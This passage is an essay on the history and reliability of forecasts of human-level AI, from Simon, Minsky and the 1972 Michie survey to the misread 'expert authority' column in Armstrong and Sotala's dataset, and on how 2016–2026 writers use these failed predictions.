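Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, followed with case studies of five predictions. They chose the proposal for the Dartmouth conference, Dreyfus's criticism of AI, the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room argument, the inventor Ray Kurzweil's predictions in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and Steve Omohundro's paper on the drives that advanced AI systems would tend to have. The list includes neither Simon's twenty-year forecast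 nor the Life quotation, although Minsky was one of the four men who wrote the Dartmouth proposal.

Armstrong and colleagues' most striking result is that Dreyfus, an outsider with an abrasive manner, was much closer to the truth than the organisers of the Dartmouth conference. The organisers were the leading experts, and by any reasonable standard their predictions should have been more reliable. MIRI's *New Paper*, which announced the study, lists expert overconfidence first among its lessons. Armstrong and colleagues also cited Darrach again for "just around the corner" and repeated the finding that experts and non-experts make similar timeline forecasts.

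### The wrong column

That finding was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column for who was an expert, but did have one for how each forecaster had reached the prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". In that column, 62 forecasts had the label "expert authority", the same as the number of experts in the paper, and the other 33 matched the number of non-experts. Sotala suggested that he and Armstrong must have misread the column, and both accepted that the finding rested on an error.

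"Expert authority" seems to have covered experts who gave no reasons and non-experts who relied on experts. An AI researcher who offered a model or an argument would therefore be counted as a non-expert. Kurzweil, Hans Moravec, I. J. Good and two others were counted in both groups because they gave reasons only sometimes. Grace found about ten obviously doubtful classifications among the 95.

One of them was Darrach, a journalist. The original label suits him well enough, since he was passing on what AI researchers had supposedly told him, but Armstrong and Sotala took it to mean "expert" and so counted his magazine report as an expert forecast. The entry presumably comes from the Life article, in which case a prediction that Minsky had disowned was used as evidence of how badly experts predict AI.

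Armstrong sent Grace a new analysis, which sorts the forecasters by occupation. "AGI researchers" are those who work specifically on general intelligence.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

These figures contradict the claim that expertise makes no difference. AGI researchers were twice as likely as other AI researchers to choose a date 10 to 25 years ahead, and people in none of these fields were the most pessimistic. Armstrong still saw a clear preference for that range in every group except people in none of these fields. Among the other AI researchers, the preference is modest. They put 23% of their forecasts more than 75 years ahead. If the remaining 77% had been spread evenly across the first 75 years, the 15-year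 range would contain a fifth of them, or about 15% of all their forecasts. It contains 27%. AI Impacts counts only 23 forecasts by such researchers in its edited version of the data, so 27% is about six forecasts.

The rest of the 2012 paper holds up better. Its argument about feedback never depended on the spreadsheet. The cluster at 16 to 25 years doesn't depend on the misread column, because 34 of the 95 forecasts (36%) fall in that range whoever made them. The resemblance between failed forecasts and later ones doesn't depend on that column either, though it still has the weaknesses it had from the start.

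The dataset also contained duplicates, survey results, repeated forecasts by the same person within ten years and some entries that were not about general AI. AI Impacts removed these, added a few forecasts and ended up with 65, but the median date stayed at 2030. The shortage of early forecasts is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to judge the era of Simon and Minsky. In *Michie and overoptimism*, Grace (2015) found only eleven from before 1980 in the original dataset, apart from the 1972 survey of computer scientists.

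## Whether the examples are used fairly, 2016 to 2026

People who cite Simon and Minsky against today's forecasts seldom write the argument from past failure out in full. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Leading experts of the 1960s and 1970s forecast human-level AI within about twenty years.
2. They were wrong.
3. Today's forecasters are no better placed than they were.
4. So today's forecasts of early human-level AI deserve little trust.

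Nobody disputes that Simon's twenty-year forecast and Minsky's 1967 forecast failed. But the argument from those failures holds only if the two men were typical of the experts of their time and today's forecasters resemble them.

### How typical the two men were

The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the usual view that around the time of the 1956 Dartmouth conference "many predicted" human-level machine intelligence within 20 years. But in the earliest known survey, of 67 computer scientists in 1972, most expected it to take longer. 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years according to Muehlhauser, and 42% in more than 50 years. The median answer was 50 years, which Grace notes is longer than in almost all later surveys.

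The survey has weaknesses. Donald Michie, the British AI researcher who published it, wrote little about its methods, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether he ran it himself. Respondents seem to have had only five possible answers, with nothing between 20 and 50 years, so someone who expected 35 years may have chosen 50. The respondents also had twelve more years of evidence than Simon had in 1960, and had seen his chess deadline pass.

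The respondents were not especially good forecasters either. When Grace wrote about them in 2015, nearly three quarters of their answers could still have come true. The deadline for the 50-year answers passed in 2022, so about 59% of all the answers have now failed. Still, the size of the error matters. If human-level AI arrived in 2032, the median respondent would have been wrong by ten years and Simon by 52.

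The only evidence about the early 1960s is the testimony of individuals. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and attended the Dartmouth conference, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. On the 1961 panel with Minsky and John Pierce, he had said that pattern recognition and translation might need a different type of computer, in which groups of components worked together and no single component had an easily described job. He thought such a machine might be very hard to invent. Today's neural networks fit his description fairly well.

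Pierce was sceptical too. When John McCarthy told him that his picture of computing was static and almost completely false, Pierce answered that he was "not at all converted". He also remarked that people like to talk about future things that nobody can prove will not happen. But Pierce had opened by saying that he was no expert on computers, and Muehlhauser found no pessimistic forecasts from AI scientists of the period besides Shannon's. Most early papers in the field gave no timeline. Researchers who expected slow progress may have had less reason to write about it.

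Readers of the business press could have known that Simon was at the optimistic end of opinion. In *Will the computer outwit man?*, a feature in Fortune, Burck (1964) discussed Newell and Simon under the heading "The optimistic extremists". Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose checkers program regularly beat him, was near the centre. But Samuel was also wrong in thinking that in twenty years or so businessmen might discuss their problems with computers almost as they did with employees.

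The same article reports that Minsky predicted computers would be smarter than people "in many ways" in thirty years, that is, in 1994. This agrees with the forecast he published in 1967 and makes the three to eight years that Life attributed to him look even more out of character.

Other evidence suggests that the pioneers really were unusually optimistic. AI Impacts (2015) found six forecasts from before 1980 in its edited version of the MIRI dataset, and all six gave a shorter wait than the dataset's median of 30 years. Half of all forecasts fall below the median, so if the early forecasters were no different from the rest, the chance that all six would do so is

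½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ × ½ = 1/64, or about 1.6%.

This calculation treats the six forecasts as independent, but the first AI researchers were a small group who knew each other's views. If the forecasts amounted to only three independent opinions, the chance would be one in eight.

They were also public statements, and people with a surprising opinion are more likely to publish it. AI Impacts found that surveys gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people, although about half of the comparisons showed no clear difference. But adding a decade to a twenty-year forecast makes thirty years, still well short of the fifty years in the 1972 survey.

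Muehlhauser concludes that the early hype was real and peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people commonly exaggerate how representative the famous quotations were. He also found that few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect after about 1973. The boom of the early 1980s was mostly about expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules to a narrow problem. The MIRI dataset has only three individual forecasts of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. So it's not true that experts have been promising human-level AI in twenty years ever since Dartmouth.

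He also asked whether the optimists would have convinced him. He thinks they might well have if he had studied the question for less than 15 hours, mostly by talking to people like Simon and Minsky. If he had spent more than 40 hours and seriously attempted a forecast, he thinks he would probably have ended up closer to Shannon and Pierce, especially after Dreyfus's paper appeared in 1965. He admits that he can't know this, and anyone making such an estimate in 2016 already knew who had been right. But if he is correct, the mistake was avoidable at the time, which reflects worse on Simon and Minsky but gives less reason to distrust experts in general.

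### A record that could only contain failures

Until human-level AI exists, the only forecasts of its arrival that anyone can score are those whose dates have passed, and all of those are wrong.

Suppose that in 1960 a hundred experts each predicted human-level AI for a different year, from 1961 to 2060, and that it will in fact arrive in 2040. At the end of 2026 there would be 66 failed forecasts and no successful ones. A critic could publish the 66 as proof that experts cannot forecast AI, and the list would leave out the expert who said 2040. Until human-level AI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed will have failed, however good or bad the forecasters are, so a record made up entirely of failures shows only that it has not arrived yet.

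A related selection effect undermines Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of failed forecasts with all forecasts. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains it with a case much like this one. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000, equal numbers of people predicted AI in ten, twenty and thirty years. By the end of 2010, all three sets of ten-year forecasts have failed, but only two sets of twenty-year forecasts and one of thirty-year forecasts. Ten-year forecasts are a third of all the forecasts but half of the failures.

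Failed forecasts should have shorter timelines than forecasts in general. Armstrong and Sotala found that the two had similar timelines, and inferred that recent forecasters were repeating old mistakes. If anything, the similarity suggests that the recent forecasts differed from the old ones.

Comparing early and late forecasts directly is better. AI Impacts compared forecasts made before and after 2000 and found that the two groups predicted very similar waits for AI. Forecasters may be ignoring new evidence and always predicting the same comfortable number of years, but an unchanged estimate can also be reasonable. If buses arrive at random, every ten minutes on average, someone who has already waited 15 minutes should still expect to wait ten more.

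The selection effect does not account for every failed forecast. Simon's four predictions of 1957 could all have come true by 1967, but the chess prediction plainly did not. Burck reports that Simon still stood by all four in 1964, when no chess program played much better than an advanced novice. Forecasters could also have been right about human-level AI by predicting that it would not arrive by some date. The 1972 respondents who expected to wait more than 20 years were right about that much.

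Simon and Minsky also expressed very little doubt. Simon wrote that machines "will be capable", and Minsky wrote in 1967 that he was "convinced". If Simon had given human-level AI a one-in-four chance by 1980, its absence that year would hardly count against him.

### Whether today's forecasters are better placed

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports that experts tend to predict AGI is 15 to 25 years away, no matter when they are asked. It notes that the median date in a 2023 survey, 2047, is still within that range, and leaves open whether recent progress has broken the pattern.

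The surveys don't show much of a tendency to place the median date a fixed number of years ahead. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, gives the results of three large surveys of AI researchers, which can be used to calculate how far ahead the median date was in each. The 1972 survey is included for comparison, although it asked a different question.

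| Year of survey | Median date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 2022 | 50 |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |

The numbers in the last column fall, which would not happen if experts always said "twenty years". But a drop of 13 years between one survey and the next suggests that their opinions are not very stable.

Better methods are only part of the difference from the 1960s. Extrapolating from computer hardware is an old idea. In 1970 the mathematician I. J. Good compared the number of neurons in the brain with the trend towards smaller components and predicted an intelligent machine in 1993, give or take ten years. That prediction also failed. Forecasters now more often say how sure they are. A forecast discussed on the blog Astral Codex Ten gives a 25% chance by 2027 of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. If 2027 passes without such a system,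 this forecaster will not have been wrong in the way that Simon was. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, published by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gives the history of the group's members' median dates since 2018.

Fortune (2025) quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that human-level AI "could come as early as 2026", and added that such predictions help to justify hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Most academics in the field appeared to be more doubtful. As in 1964, the earliest dates came from prominent people with a stake in the result, and it would be a mistake to take their dates for the opinion of the whole field. Amodei's "could", like Minsky's "may" in 1961, also makes his statement very hard to refute.

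### How people use the examples now

Boys Who Cried AI, the website that publishes AGIRecord's entries, collects only predictions that turned out to be incorrect, which builds in the selection effect. Its entry on Minsky gives the Life quotation as his own words, with a deadline of 1978 and an "interview" as the source, and leaves out his denial. *Overly Optimistic AI Predictions*, a list from an online course, quotes his 1967 forecast instead, which is a safer choice. The list is meant to help readers calibrate their expectations about current forecasts, but it can't do that because it includes errors in only one direction.

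Dominitz and Manski (2025), who are also sceptics, use Simon more carefully in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*. They date his sentence correctly to 1960, quote the next sentence, about comparative advantage, and use the quotation only to show that such predictions are not new. Their case against superintelligence is about missing data, and Simon's record has no bearing on whether it is right. For example, if many people refuse to report their earnings in a survey, surveying more people will not reveal what the refusers earn if the refusal rate stays the same. Only a different kind of data or an assumption can help, and Dominitz and Manski see no sign that current machine learning is on course to handle this problem better than people do.

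Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, relies more on history. According to *Do LLMs Understand?*, Thoughtful Technologist's summary of one of his debates, he described three generations of hype about imminent human-level intelligence, all of them wrong. In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says one of these failures came about because Newell and Simon thought of problem solving as a search through possible solutions and did not realise how quickly most searches become impossible as the problem grows. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare, and with 20 cities he has about 60 million billion.

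This is a much stronger argument than the bare list of failures, because it identifies what went wrong and lets people ask whether today's systems face the same obstacle. LeCun thinks large language models, the systems behind chatbots, still lack a good way to search, and others can dispute that on the evidence.

The Google DeepMind paper uses Simon's forecast but rejects the sceptical conclusion. It pairs him with the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who dismissed energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine" days before Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction. Because Simon was too hopeful and his fellow laureate too dismissive, the paper recommends caution about any single timeline and treats human-level AI before 2030 as plausible. This is the fairest recent use of Simon's forecast. But the same paragraph repeats Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts predict no differently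 from non-experts, which Grace had traced to a misread column nine years earlier.

Some people go further and consider a failed forecaster worth reading. Good once guessed that an "intelligence explosion", in which machines design ever better machines, would start in about 1978. In the LessWrong post *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) calls Good's idea "increasingly relevant" because the AI Futures Project now estimates that such an explosion will start in 2027. Good's date was as bad as Simon's, but his reasoning about what would follow did not depend on the date.

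None of these recent works mentions Minsky's denial where it discusses old forecasts. Only Boys Who Cried AI really needed to, since it is the only one that uses the Life quotation.

### "Any work" in 2026

Simon's sentence looks most accurate for intellectual work. When jefftk read Good's paper in November 2026, he discussed it with the AI model Claude and had it write an appendix on technical ideas he did not know enough to judge. He also cites recent progress in automating AI research.

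AI does less well on messy work. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes experiments in which AI managers run a real cafe and shop, dealing with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The programme's host calls the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting.

Physical work is further behind. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun called systems that manipulate language "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world". He had an interest in saying this, because his new company had raised over $1 billion to develop an alternative. He also credits other neural networks with the automatic braking that has reduced frontal collisions in Europe, but braking a car is a much narrower task than doing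 any manual job a person can do. Simon's forecast is therefore still false, 46 years after its deadline.

Many current forecasts do not require machines to do "any work", as Simon's did. Google DeepMind's paper, for instance, defines the AI it covers as matching the top 1% of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Such AI could exist while people still did physical work, such as driving bulldozers. The failure of Simon's forecast is therefore weaker evidence against a forecast about office work than it first appears.

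### The date and the possibility

Simon's sentence contains two claims, that machines can become capable of any human work and that this would take no more than twenty years. The second proved false, but that does not refute the first. Even LeCun accepts the first claim and disputes only when and how it will come true. He told Manyika there was "no question" in his mind that machines would one day match people in all domains. At Brown he said that AI had always been harder than people thought, and that in five years researchers might at best believe they were on a good path.

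In *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), the economist John Quiggin makes the familiar joke that superhuman AI, like fusion power, is 20 years away. Less than three weeks later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* (Brooks, 2026) that practical fusion looked more and more likely within ten to twenty years. Brooks warns that today's machine learning may stop producing successes, as steam power did around 1900. He also warns that technologies that do not work yet can start to work. Steam engines pumped water out of mines for more than fifty years before a separate condenser made them efficient enough to power factories.

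Confident negative forecasts have failed too. In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation needs intuition and that computers cannot have any, but machines now translate routinely. In 1964 Samuel said that people could make a machine appear smarter than themselves only if they were actually smarter than it, or at least understood more. Programs have since beaten the best Go players using methods quite unlike human ones.

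LeCun himself made a negative forecast in the spring of 2025. He told the Big Technology Podcast that language models were not good at finding new solutions to new problems, and that this would take a different kind of system. AI systems have since solved famous open problems in mathematics. LeCun could reply that systems which generate many candidate answers and select the best are no longer pure language models, a distinction he draws in his conversation with Manyika. But anyone who relied on his remarks to predict what AI would be doing by the end of 2026 would have been badly misled.
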